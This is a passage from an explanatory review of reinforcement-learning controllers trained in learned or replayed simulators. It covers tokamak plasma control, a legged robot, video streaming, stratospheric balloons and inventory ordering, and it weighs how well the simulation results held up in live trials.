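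Sonker, Hu and colleagues compared their policy with model predictive control in simulation. The policy scored −299 on rotation and the best version of model predictive control scored −304, a difference well within the margin of error. They ruled out model predictive control because it needed 42 milliseconds per decision. But their version searched many candidate plans in the full recurrent simulator, and the speed objection does not apply to the linear method that had already run on the machine.

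Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two on DIII-D, though one need not take many shots. If the two controllers were equally good, the trained policy would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing better in all of five matched pairs of shots.

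## Deployments on other tokamaks and on a walking robot

The DIII-D teams trained on logged shots, varied the dynamics by drawing ensemble members and used no uncertainty penalty. Engineers at TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, instead fitted a single learned simulator and varied its parameters at random. Engineers at HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu, combined five simulators to make the predictions more accurate. Engineers working on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, built a network with five outputs and penalized the policy where the outputs disagreed.

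### Planning the end of a shot on TCV

In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) planned the rampdown, the last phase of a shot. In this phase, operators lower the plasma's current and stored energy until losing the plasma would do little harm. Rampdowns tend to push the plasma towards several stability limits at once. On JET, a large European tokamak, most disruptions in a recent high-performance campaign happened during rampdown. In one type of plasma there, raising the current by about 15% increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

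Wang and colleagues had 311 rampdowns to train on and 131 more for checking. Only five came from plasmas with the high pressure and density they wanted to control, and all five were incomplete. Earlier simulators made only of neural networks had often needed thousands of shots. To manage with fewer, the team built equations for energy and particle balance into the simulator and used networks for the uncertain parts. One network corrects a standard formula for how long the plasma holds its heat, by at most 25% in either direction.

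They varied this one simulator by multiplying its uncertain terms by random factors. The factor for how long the plasma holds its heat, for example, had a standard deviation of 7.5%. They also varied the plasma's starting state. They based some of these ranges on past control errors or on the simulator's prediction errors, and chose others by judgement. Each random factor therefore represents a source of error that someone identified and gave a range. The members of an ensemble can also differ because of errors nobody thought of, but their differences don't reveal errors they all share.

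Training produced a schedule instead of a feedback policy. Its only input is time, $a = \pi(t)$, and it sets in advance how the plasma's current, height, width and beam heating should change. The team programmed the schedule into TCV's control system, which carried it out. Because the schedule cannot respond to the plasma's actual state, the same commands have to work across the random versions used in training.

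The reward penalizes time, current, stored energy and crossing a stability limit. The last penalty applies only if more than 5% of the simulated versions cross the limit, because a schedule that is safe in every version would probably be too slow. But if a fault occurs in 3% of episodes and always causes the plasma to cross a limit that nothing else makes it cross, the penalty stays at zero, and training does little to prepare the policy for this rare fault.

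### The error missing from training

The goal of the 2024 experiment was to bring the current down to 40 kiloamperes and the stored energy to 0.5 kilojoules without a disruption.

| Shots | Schedule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Existing schedule | Disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes and 4 kilojoules |
| 81635, 81741, 81745 | Optimized | Team found and traced a software fault in position control |
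| 81751 | Optimized, fault fixed | Plasma moved vertically and disrupted |
| 81830, 82875, 82876 | Optimized with gap errors in training | Ended at low current and energy |
| 82877, 82878 | The same, starting from 170 kiloamperes instead of 140 | Ended below 40 kiloamperes |

A tall plasma that drifts up or down keeps going unless the controllers and the surrounding metal slow it. The *growth rate* measures how fast the plasma runs away. In shot 81751, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall departed slightly from the schedule, and the growth rate rose about tenfold. The plasma then ran away vertically and disrupted.

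In every training episode, the gap had followed the schedule exactly. An ensemble would not have revealed the danger, because each member would have received the same planned gap, at which the growth rate was tolerable.

The team added random gap errors to the training and optimized the schedule again. The new schedule shrinks the plasma's width less, which keeps it closer to the outer wall, whose metal helps hold it steady. In shot 82875, the gap deviated from the schedule by a similar amount, and the growth rate hardly changed. However, when the gap was close to its planned value, the new shot had a higher growth rate than the old one.

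Training without gap errors would not favour the new schedule. Suppose the limit on the growth rate is 0.75. The old schedule has a growth rate of 0.3 at the planned gap and 3 when the gap is off, while the new one has 0.5 and 0.6. If the gap is always as planned, neither schedule crosses the limit, so the penalty does not distinguish them. If the gap is off in a fifth of the episodes, the old schedule crosses the limit in 20% of all episodes, above the 5% threshold, and the new one never crosses it.

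This comparison is based on two shots. The team had also refitted the simulator to new data, including shot 81751, so the random gap errors may not explain all of the improvement. The physical explanation is still plausible and agrees with the measured growth rates.

Sensor faults show the same pattern. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a physics simulator to control DIII-D's plasma shape, switching off a random 30% or so of its magnetic sensors in each episode because a similar share was out of service on the machine. In one of two real discharges, the policy still missed its target for a key point on the plasma's boundary by 6.9 centimetres, compared with 1.0 and 2.8 in two simulators, possibly because the working sensors had a constant offset that the training did not include.

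### How strong the TCV evidence is

Wang and colleagues compared their shots with the only five earlier rampdowns in the database from similar high-performance plasmas. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which considers only the order of the results. Excluding the two shots spent on the software fault left seven. For the current left at the end, the p-value was then 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2.4% of the time. With those two shots included, it was 0.12. For the stored energy, the p-value was 0.0025 without the two shots and 0.0020 with them.

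If the test was two-sided, 0.0025 is the lowest p-value that comparing seven shots with five can give, so all seven ended with less energy than every baseline shot. One of the seven, shot 81751, disrupted. A shot can therefore count as an improvement even if the plasma is lost, because the test measures how much energy was left to damage the machine.

Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and tokamaks drift, with uncontrolled factors such as wall condition affecting the outcome. The team also changed the schedule several times along the way, so the test compares a whole development effort with the baseline. The last five shots all ended at low current and energy. Treating them as five independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, but the shots used several schedules and two starting currents.

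On the final run day, the team tested extrapolation by raising the starting current about 20%, to 170 kiloamperes. The logged data included no high-performance rampdowns at that level. The team recorded the simulator's predictions before the shots, and in shot 82878 the measurements stayed largely within the predicted range. Most of the error came from poor control of the plasma's shape.

In shot 82877 the beams lost power, and a tearing instability was already present when the rampdown began. Training had included neither problem. The plasma strayed further from the predictions but did not disrupt, which the paper calls fortunate. A schedule can survive an error that nobody simulated, but we can't estimate how often it will from its results in simulation.

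Refitting the simulator and the schedule together took less than ten hours on one graphics processor, so the team could repeat both between run days. An early schedule held the current constant at first, to keep the density below its limit while the plasma emptied. After more refitting, the schedule in shot 82876 could lower the current at once. Refitting also gives some protection against drift, since each refit includes the machine's latest shots, but the approach works only if the machine can tolerate a few failures while the engineers learn what to include. Wang and colleagues note that the schedules were simple enough that an expert with access to the same simulator might have found similar ones.

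### Controlling the magnets of HL-3

A schedule works for a rampdown, but holding a plasma's shape needs constant feedback. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, trained a policy that sets the voltages of 17 magnet coils a thousand times a second. It receives the plasma current and six numbers describing its shape and position, together with a target for each.

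The team built the learned simulator from 832 successful shots, combining five independently trained recurrent networks to improve accuracy. To limit compounding error, they fed the networks real measurements early in training and gradually replaced these with the networks' own predictions. With all its refinements, the simulator's average error was at least 59% lower than a standard recurrent network's.

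Wu and colleagues do not describe drawing one network per episode, randomizing parameters or penalizing disagreement. Every training episode starts from the state of the same logged shot, number 6226, at 1.5 seconds, and the targets are the values that shot later reached. Training takes 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

The team moved the policy to the tokamak without further adjustment. During their first campaign, the vertical position control was still in development and many shots were unstable. The policy controlled three usable shots for 100 milliseconds each. Disruptions often followed when the ordinary controllers took over again. Wu and colleagues attribute these disruptions to the ordinary controllers, which could not yet suppress the voltage changes after the switch. The shots do not rule out the possibility that the policy had left the plasma harder to hold.

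In a second campaign, with better position control, the same policy ran for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds in three shots, and none disrupted. That brought its total time controlling a real plasma to just over one second. In its longest run, shot 12781, the policy followed the targets for the plasma's width, height-to-width ratio, and upper and lower *triangularity* (how D-shaped the cross-section is).

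The radial and vertical positions stayed offset from their targets, although the policy had kept both within a centimetre in simulation. The team gives disturbance from gas injection and heating as one reason. The simulator's 44 inputs describe neither, so all five networks lack this information.

HL-3's existing controller regulates only the plasma's current and position, so there was no baseline for the policy's shape control. In shot 12777, the team froze the voltages for 30 milliseconds when the policy's control period ended, and the plasma's current and shape began to oscillate. This shows that the plasma needed feedback, but any competent controller would do better than frozen voltages.

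The second campaign is more informative about drift because it reused the first campaign's policy about 6,000 shot numbers later, after the machine's vertical control had changed. A likely reason the policy still worked is that the coils act on the plasma through magnetic laws that upgrades hardly affect, whereas temperature and rotation depend on things that do change.

### A changed target and a higher current

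In shot 6698 the team set the targets for upper and lower triangularity 0.2 below the values used in training, and the policy had 100 milliseconds to respond.

| | At 1.61 s | At 1.69 s | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper triangularity | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.128 |
| Lower triangularity | 0.589 | 0.423 | 0.396 |

Over these 80 milliseconds the policy closed 97% of the gap for the upper value and 86% for the lower one. This tests generalization, because the policy had trained on the targets of a single shot. It probably worked because the simulated plasma strayed from those targets during training, so the policy learned to correct a range of errors. The result covers one moderate change, in one shot, to a quantity that the coils control fairly directly.

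The simulator itself generalized less well to a higher current. Wu and colleagues fitted a version to shots between 300 and 600 kiloamperes and used it to predict shots at 700. In one example it was off by 153 kiloamperes, although its shape predictions remained acceptable. Adding two to four shots at 700 kiloamperes to the fitting data cut the error by 90%. A little data from the new conditions was far more useful than the hundreds of shots from the old ones, as the refitting between run days on TCV also suggests.

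### A walking robot and a penalty on disagreement

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter built their simulator for ANYmal D, a robot with 12 motorized joints. One recurrent network reads the last 32 states and commands, and five small networks, called heads, each predict the next state from its output. The average of the five predictions becomes the simulator's next state, and the reward is reduced in proportion to their disagreement. PPO trains the policy on simulated runs of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking.

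Unlike the random factors on TCV, this penalty does not require anyone to identify an error in advance. It applies wherever the logged data do not constrain the heads to agree. It would not have detected the gap error on TCV, which arose because the machine did not carry out the command it received.

The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With a weight of 0.5 or less, policies exploited the model, earning high rewards in the simulator but doing badly on the true dynamics. With a weight of 2 or more, the robot stood still, a state the heads agree about, or made small, useless movements. A weight of 1 gave good walking. Like the benchmark studies of penalties, this study found the best weight by testing on the true system. A robot can fall a few times while engineers look for the right weight, but Char and colleagues had no spare shots on DIII-D for such tuning.

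The team also compared methods on three simulated robots, with logs of differing quality. For a robot arm reaching towards a point, training without a penalty did little harm if the log covered the task well. For the two walking robots, training without a penalty led to collisions and falls. Simulator errors do more harm in walking because a robot that has fallen cannot correct its mistake.

### What the robot showed on hardware

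The team recorded about an hour of walking on the real robot, or 180,000 time steps. An existing controller drove the robot in randomly chosen directions inside a safety boundary, with little human help. The paper's first version reports that a policy trained only on this data walked on the hardware, and supports this with a video but no measurements.

An appendix to that version qualifies the result. The hour of data contained no falls or collisions, so the simulator had learned only good walking, and the penalty kept the policy close to it. The log also did not record when the feet and knees touched the ground. The reward depends on these contacts, so training on the real data alone was unstable, and the team recommends adding data from a physics simulator.

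The later version's abstract goes further, reporting deployments on ANYmal D and a humanoid robot and stating that adding real data to the simulator's training produced policies that beat strong controllers trained only in physics simulation. ETH Zurich, where the three work, makes a similar claim on the project's web page and describes the policies as comparable to such controllers before the real data was added. Neither statement gives the size of the differences or the number of trials.

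### An outside check of the robot's simulator

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the code and trained model that the ETH team released. The heads' disagreement ranked the simulator's errors nearly correctly (rank correlation 0.90 after 100 steps) but greatly understated their size. The one-standard-deviation range contained 4.6% of outcomes, when it should contain about 68%. The audit data may have been part of the training set, so the model's errors on new data could be larger.

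The five heads are overconfident partly because they share the recurrent network that supplies their input. Any two have 89% of their parameters in common, so their predictions can differ only in how they use that network's output. Five networks that Singh trained separately were about twice as well calibrated, though still far too confident. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads at each step, which prevents their differences from building up. When each head instead ran on its own predictions, as in per-episode sampling, the range contained 33% of outcomes.

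The disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 to match the errors one step ahead and by 31 to match them after 100 steps. Because the understatement grows, a single larger penalty weight can't correct it throughout the run. A weight that suits the first step is almost five times too small by the end, while one chosen for the end penalizes the early steps too heavily.

Too large a penalty can also reward a policy for ending its run early, which has nothing to do with caution. If each step earns 1 and the penalty subtracts 1.5, a run of 100 steps scores −50, while a run that ends after one step scores −0.5. Singh saw this in other simulators, where the heads disagreed more than those of the released model and the same penalty led policies to end their simulated episodes at once.

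Singh then looked for a link between accurate prediction and good walking by training policies in many simulators and testing them in a hand-built physics model of the robot. Eighteen of the simulators were copies of the released model that had been trained a little further on data from that physics model. All 18 predicted better than the released model both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. As few as 20 further training steps were enough to stop the released model from producing a policy that walked. Shi and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between prediction and control on a simulated tokamak. Singh's tests cover one robot, one gait and flat ground, and none ran on hardware, so they don't show how the released model's policies compare on the real ANYmal.

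## Field trials with comparison groups: video streaming, balloons and inventory

The tokamak teams could compare a trained policy with an alternative in a handful of shots at most, but engineers who stream video, steer balloons or order stock for warehouses can run such comparisons for months. Several teams have tested policies trained on replayed historical conditions against an existing method on the live system. Most of these policies were trained without an ensemble of learned simulators, so their trials are evidence about replay alone. The trials provide far more data than fusion experiments can. One video trial covers 13 years of viewing, whereas all of DIII-D's shots since 1986 add up to little more than a week of plasma.

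### Pensieve and the choice of picture quality

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk in several versions, from small and blurred to large and sharp. An *adaptive bitrate algorithm* picks the version of the next chunk while the viewer watches the chunks already downloaded, called the buffer. If it picks large chunks on a slow connection, the buffer empties and playback stalls.

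Pensieve, which Hongzi Mao, Ravi Netravali and Mohammad Alizadeh published in 2017, is a neural-network policy for this choice, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Its reward favours a high bitrate (more data per second of video) and penalizes stalls and abrupt changes. Each episode replays a *trace*, a recorded sequence of download speeds. The rest of such a simulator is simple arithmetic. If the buffer holds $b_t$ seconds of video, the next chunk has size $s_t$ and lasts $T$ seconds, and the trace gives a speed of $c_t$, then

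$$b_{t+1} = \max(0,\ b_t - s_t/c_t) + T.$$

In tests on recorded traces and short runs on real networks, Pensieve's designers reported gains of 12% to 25% over earlier algorithms.

### A randomized trial with 13 years of video

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) tested Pensieve on Puffer, a free website the team built to stream live American television. The site randomly assigned each visit to one of five algorithms without telling the viewer which. The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams.

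| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans ahead, using a network trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC | Plans ahead, using an average of the last five speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Buffer-based rule | Picks larger chunks when the buffer is fuller | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Policy trained on replayed traces | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
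| Robust MPC | Like MPC, but more cautious | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve did not beat the buffer-based rule, which is a few lines of arithmetic. Its picture quality was 0.30 decibels lower on a standard measure of similarity to the original video. It stalled for about 6 seconds an hour and the rule for about 7, but this difference of roughly 10% is smaller than the margin of error, which was 13% to 21% of each algorithm's stall rate.

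The margins are this wide even with at least 2.5 years of video per algorithm because only 4% of streams stalled and a few viewers watched for very long periods. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably tell apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Earlier studies claimed gains of that size from experiments lasting hours or days.

A policy like Pensieve's did bring a small gain when Facebook tested it on 30 million streams. According to a 2019 draft of *Learning in situ* by Yan and colleagues, the bitrate rose by 1.6% and the share of time spent stalled did not detectably change.

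### Possible reasons for Pensieve's result

Pensieve's training traces came from American and Norwegian measurements whose speeds differed markedly from those on Puffer. To test whether this mismatch explained the result, Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on traces from real Puffer sessions and ran a second trial of 244,028 streams in January 2020. The new version did better than the original but was still significantly worse than both the buffer-based rule and Fugu, so replaying runs from the right population was not enough to match them.

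Another possible reason is that Pensieve was trained to raise the bitrate, while the trial measured picture quality. Unlike the other four algorithms, Pensieve also did not receive the quality of each available chunk. These differences probably explain part of the gap in picture quality. But the buffer-based rule also delivered a higher bitrate than Pensieve, even though Pensieve's reward favoured bitrate.

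Fugu, the only algorithm to beat the simple rule on both stalls and quality, uses learning for a narrower task. Its network predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to download, and a conventional planner uses those predictions to choose the next few chunks. The planner replans after every chunk, as PETS does on simulated robots. The real download time is known within seconds of each prediction, which leaves little room for model exploitation. The network predicts a range of download times, and a version that predicted a single time stalled about five times as much, though that comparison used only 39 days of video.

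Yan and colleagues also trained Fugu's network in an emulator, which runs the real streaming software over an artificial connection whose capacity follows a recorded trace. This version did worse than every other algorithm on the live site. Pensieve had stalled the least in the same emulator, so a test there would have had a different winner from the live trial.

The team retrained Fugu's network every day on the previous two weeks of data and compared it with copies trained up to 11 months earlier. Over 490,596 streams, they found no benefit from daily retraining, so drift, a major worry on tokamaks, did not show up. They suspect that old versions would eventually become stale.

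### When the logged speed depends on the logged choice

Download speeds break the exogeneity condition, because a connection needs time to reach full speed and a small chunk may finish before it does.

Suppose a connection can carry 10 megabits per second but loses half a second at the start of each chunk. A 2-megabit chunk takes 0.7 seconds, so the log records a speed of 2.9 megabits per second. A 10-megabit chunk takes 1.5 seconds, for a speed of 6.7. If an engineer replays the logged speed of 2.9 for a policy that picks the large chunk, the simulated download takes 3.5 seconds. With two-second chunks, the simulated buffer shrinks by 1.5 seconds per large chunk, while the real one would grow by half a second. Training in this simulator would teach the policy to avoid large chunks on a connection that can carry them.

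CausalSim, the method of Alomar and colleagues mentioned earlier, infers the condition of the network and replays that instead of the speed. (Alizadeh, one of Pensieve's designers, is also one of its authors.) In the simplest version of the inference, the recorded speed is a product,

$$m = a \cdot u,$$

where $u$ depends only on the network and $a$ only on the chosen chunk size. Suppose one group of viewers always received small chunks and averaged 3 megabits per second, and another always received large chunks and averaged 6. If a random draw decided who joined which group, both groups have the same average $u$, so the factor of two must come from $a$. A session that recorded a speed of 4 with small chunks would have recorded 8 with large ones. Without random assignment the calculation fails. If viewers with fast connections had received large chunks more often, for example, the factor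 of two would mix the effect of chunk size with the effect of the connection.

Real connections do not follow such a simple product, so the full method uses neural networks. An estimator infers the connection's condition from the recorded speed and choice, and a predictor uses that estimate to predict what would have happened under a different choice. During training, a classifier learns to identify which algorithm was running from the estimate alone. Training adjusts the estimator until the classifier does no better than chance, because random assignment makes the connection's condition independent of the algorithm.

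Alomar and colleagues tested this on more than 230,000 streams from Puffer, recorded between July 2020 and June 2021 on slow connections. They left out the data for one algorithm, predicted its stall rate from the logs of the others, and compared the prediction with the stall rate its viewers had experienced.

| Simulator | Error in the predicted stall rate |
|---|---|
| Plain replay of recorded speeds | 49–68% |
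| Neural network fitted to the logs, without correction | 29–187% |
| CausalSim | 2–28% |

The middle row is the relevant one for tokamaks. A learned simulator that takes a policy-dependent quantity from the log as an input inherits the bias of plain replay, and here it was sometimes far worse than replay. The uncorrected simulators tended to predict that the new algorithm would behave like the one that produced the log. When the two algorithms made similar choices, all three simulators did well, and in about 30% of the comparisons the uncorrected network was slightly better than CausalSim. The error grew as the algorithms' choices diverged, so it is largest for a policy that departs from past practice.

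BOLA, another published algorithm, had stalled 82% more than the buffer-based rule on Puffer. The team then simulated more than 150 variants of the two algorithms in two days and chose a version of BOLA with new settings. Plain replay predicted that this version would stall 34% more than the buffer-based rule, while CausalSim predicted that the rule would stall 58% more than the new version. In a new live trial, the rule stalled 43% more than the new version. The differences in picture quality were too uncertain to rank the two.

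This is a single tuned variant with two adjustable settings, so it can exploit a simulator's errors much less than a neural network can. Alomar and colleagues leave reinforcement learning inside CausalSim to future work, so they do not show whether Pensieve would have beaten the simple rule if it had been trained on corrected traces.

### Balloons and recorded winds

Wind is much closer to an ideal quantity for replay, because a balloon's controller does not affect it. Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines, so the controller had to keep them near a chosen place on the ground by moving them up or down to find wind blowing in a useful direction.

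Replayed historical winds are only approximate, because measurements in the stratosphere are sparse and the records are largely reconstructions by weather models. A balloon that flew on a given day would have met somewhat different winds. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) added artificially generated noise to the historical winds, turning each record into many slightly different ones. Like an ensemble of simulators for a tokamak, the noise varies what the engineers do not know, while the replayed record keeps the overall pattern of winds realistic.

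The trained controller did better than Loon's previous one in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean. The previous controller followed procedures that engineers wrote by hand, which makes it a more demanding baseline than the frozen voltages on HL-3. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the trained controller as part of the regular navigation system and, as far as the company knew, the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system.

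Balloons over the same region in the same weeks meet much the same weather. The number of independent conditions tested is therefore closer to the number of distinct wind patterns in 39 days than to the number of flight hours, just as repeated simulations of one tokamak shot count as one run. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) provides a public simulator of the task, which lets other researchers compare controllers, but only in simulation.

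### Ordering stock from past demand

A retailer that orders too little of a product loses sales, and one that orders too much pays for goods that sit in a warehouse. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, most of them at Amazon, trained a policy that decides every week how much of each product to order. Each episode replays the history of one product. If $I_t$ is the stock left at the end of week $t$, $q_t$ is the quantity that arrives and $D_t$ is the demand, then

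$$I_t = \max(I_{t-1} + q_t - D_t,\ 0).$$

The policy's orders determine $q_t$, and the log supplies demand, purchase cost and selling price. Madeka and colleagues treat all three as exogenous. Customers mostly decide what they want without knowing how much is in the warehouse, and the retailer sets many prices by matching its competitors'. The formula for stock is exact, so the simulator needs no learned model of how stock changes once ordered goods arrive.

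The log still has gaps, some of them caused by the old ordering policy. When a product runs out, the log records sales but misses unmet demand. Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. Suppose 700 people see the page while the product is in stock and 35 buy it, and another 300 see it after it has sold out. At the same 5% rate, those 300 would have bought 15 units, so the estimated demand is 50 units. The correction assumes that people who visit during a stock-out are as likely to buy as anyone else. If the same customers keep checking back, it overstates demand.

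Delivery times are also missing for weeks with no orders, so the simulator draws them from a forecast. It assumes that suppliers deliver every order in full. Madeka and colleagues warn that these inaccuracies could cancel an improvement seen in simulation. If suppliers often deliver too little, for example, a policy that buys more may do better than the simulator predicts, because the spare stock covers the shortfalls.

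They fitted the policy to 104 weeks of data on 80,000 products. They prove that the error in a policy's replayed score shrinks with the square root of the number of products if the products are independent. But the data for all 80,000 cover the same two years, so a shock that affects every product at once, such as a recession, appears at most once.

In a test on 19 later weeks, the trained policy scored 79 and a standard ordering rule scored 65, on a scale where a policy that knew the future would score 100. The team then ran a 26-week live trial that randomly assigned 10,000 products to the trained policy or the existing production system. The trained policy held about 12% less stock (±6 points), and revenue did not detectably change.

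### Deliveries that depend on the order

*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) re-examined that trial. It estimated that the policy reduced stock by 15% and found that the policy ordered 31% more. The policy had been trained to maximise a reward of revenue minus purchase costs, but this reward did not detectably change.

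The follow-up drops the assumption that orders arrive in full. An order may arrive in several shipments or only in part, and the ordering system may round it up to the supplier's minimum. If a supplier has $U$ units available and the retailer orders $a$, then $\min(U, a)$ units arrive in total. The supply $U$ is exogenous but the delivery is not, just as network capacity is exogenous but download speed is not. $U$ can be read from the log only when the supplier fell short. If an order for 100 brings 75, the supplier had 75, but if an order for 50 brings 50, the supplier had at least 50. The logged delivery of 50 is therefore not enough to simulate a policy that would have ordered 200.

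Andaz and colleagues therefore trained a network on past orders to predict deliveries from order size, and replayed everything else. In this simulator, a policy trained with the old assumptions earned 10% more reward than the baseline, and one trained with the predicted deliveries earned 18% more. They then ran two more randomized trials against the production system, each with thousands of products over several months.

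| | Trial 1 (old deliveries) | Trial 2 (learned deliveries) | Trial 3 (learned deliveries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No detectable change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No detectable change |
| Sales | No detectable change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The later trials showed real gains, but these were about a fifth or a sixth of the 18% predicted in simulation. Part of the gap may come from the baselines, since the simple rule in the simulator may be weaker than the production system. The better delivery model is a likely reason for the change from Trial 1, but this is unproved because the trials took place at different times.

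In Trial 3, Andaz and colleagues compared the delivery network's errors on products that the trained policy controlled with its errors on products that the old system controlled, a check that no tokamak team has been able to make. The accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, so the simulator remained accurate on the real system under the policy trained in it. But in this trial the trained policy ordered about as much in total as the old system, so the test covers only a modest departure from past behaviour.

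*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 a policy trained on past demand was managing the replenishment of all products that Alibaba sells on its Tmall platform, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The network chooses a target for total stock, and the order is that target minus the stock the company already holds or expects to receive. This builds feedback into the policy, because an unexpected surge in sales automatically raises the next order.

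Xie and colleagues estimate the demand hidden by stock-outs from the time of day the product ran out, and they train with fixed delivery times. They acknowledge that the policy may keep too little stock if real delivery times vary a lot. They take the policy's success in real use as a sign that these simplifications are good enough. This is weaker evidence than testing the simplifications directly, because a policy can succeed despite an error in its training.

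Experiments with artificial data also show that a policy can overfit to replayed histories. Amazon's training method directly calculates how each network weight affects the total simulated reward. It did worse than standard reinforcement learning when trained on few histories, but the gap closed with many.

### Does exogeneity account for the results?

| System | Replayed quantity | Can the policy change it? | Live result |
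|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Download speed | Yes, with every choice | Worse picture than a simple rule, similar stalls |
| Balloons | Wind | No | Better than the previous controller |
| Inventory, first trial | Demand, prices, delivery times | Hardly, but stock-outs hide demand | Less stock, no detectable change in reward |
| Inventory, later trials | Demand and prices, with learned deliveries | Hardly; the delivery model allows for order size | Reward up by about 3% |

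The order of the results fits the theory, since the policy that most affected its replayed input did worst against its baseline. But results from three fields can't settle the matter, because the fields differ in many other ways. Pensieve's baseline was an unusually good simple rule, and its reward did not match the trial's measure of quality. Inventory also has an exact formula for stock, which network connections lack.

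Comparisons within video streaming separate the causes better. Pensieve retrained on Puffer's own traces had the right population of connections, but the recorded speeds depended on the logged choices, and it still lost. When Fugu's network was trained in the emulator, recorded speeds could respond to chunk size because the emulator ran real network software. But the emulated connections were unlike Puffer's, and that version failed badly. Replay therefore needs inputs that the controller's choices don't affect and recordings that cover the conditions it will meet.

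The clearest test of exogeneity alone is the retuned version of BOLA, because plain replay and CausalSim evaluated it from the same logs. They gave opposite predictions about whether it would stall more or less than the buffer-based rule, and the live trial matched the prediction from CausalSim, which corrected for the logged choices.
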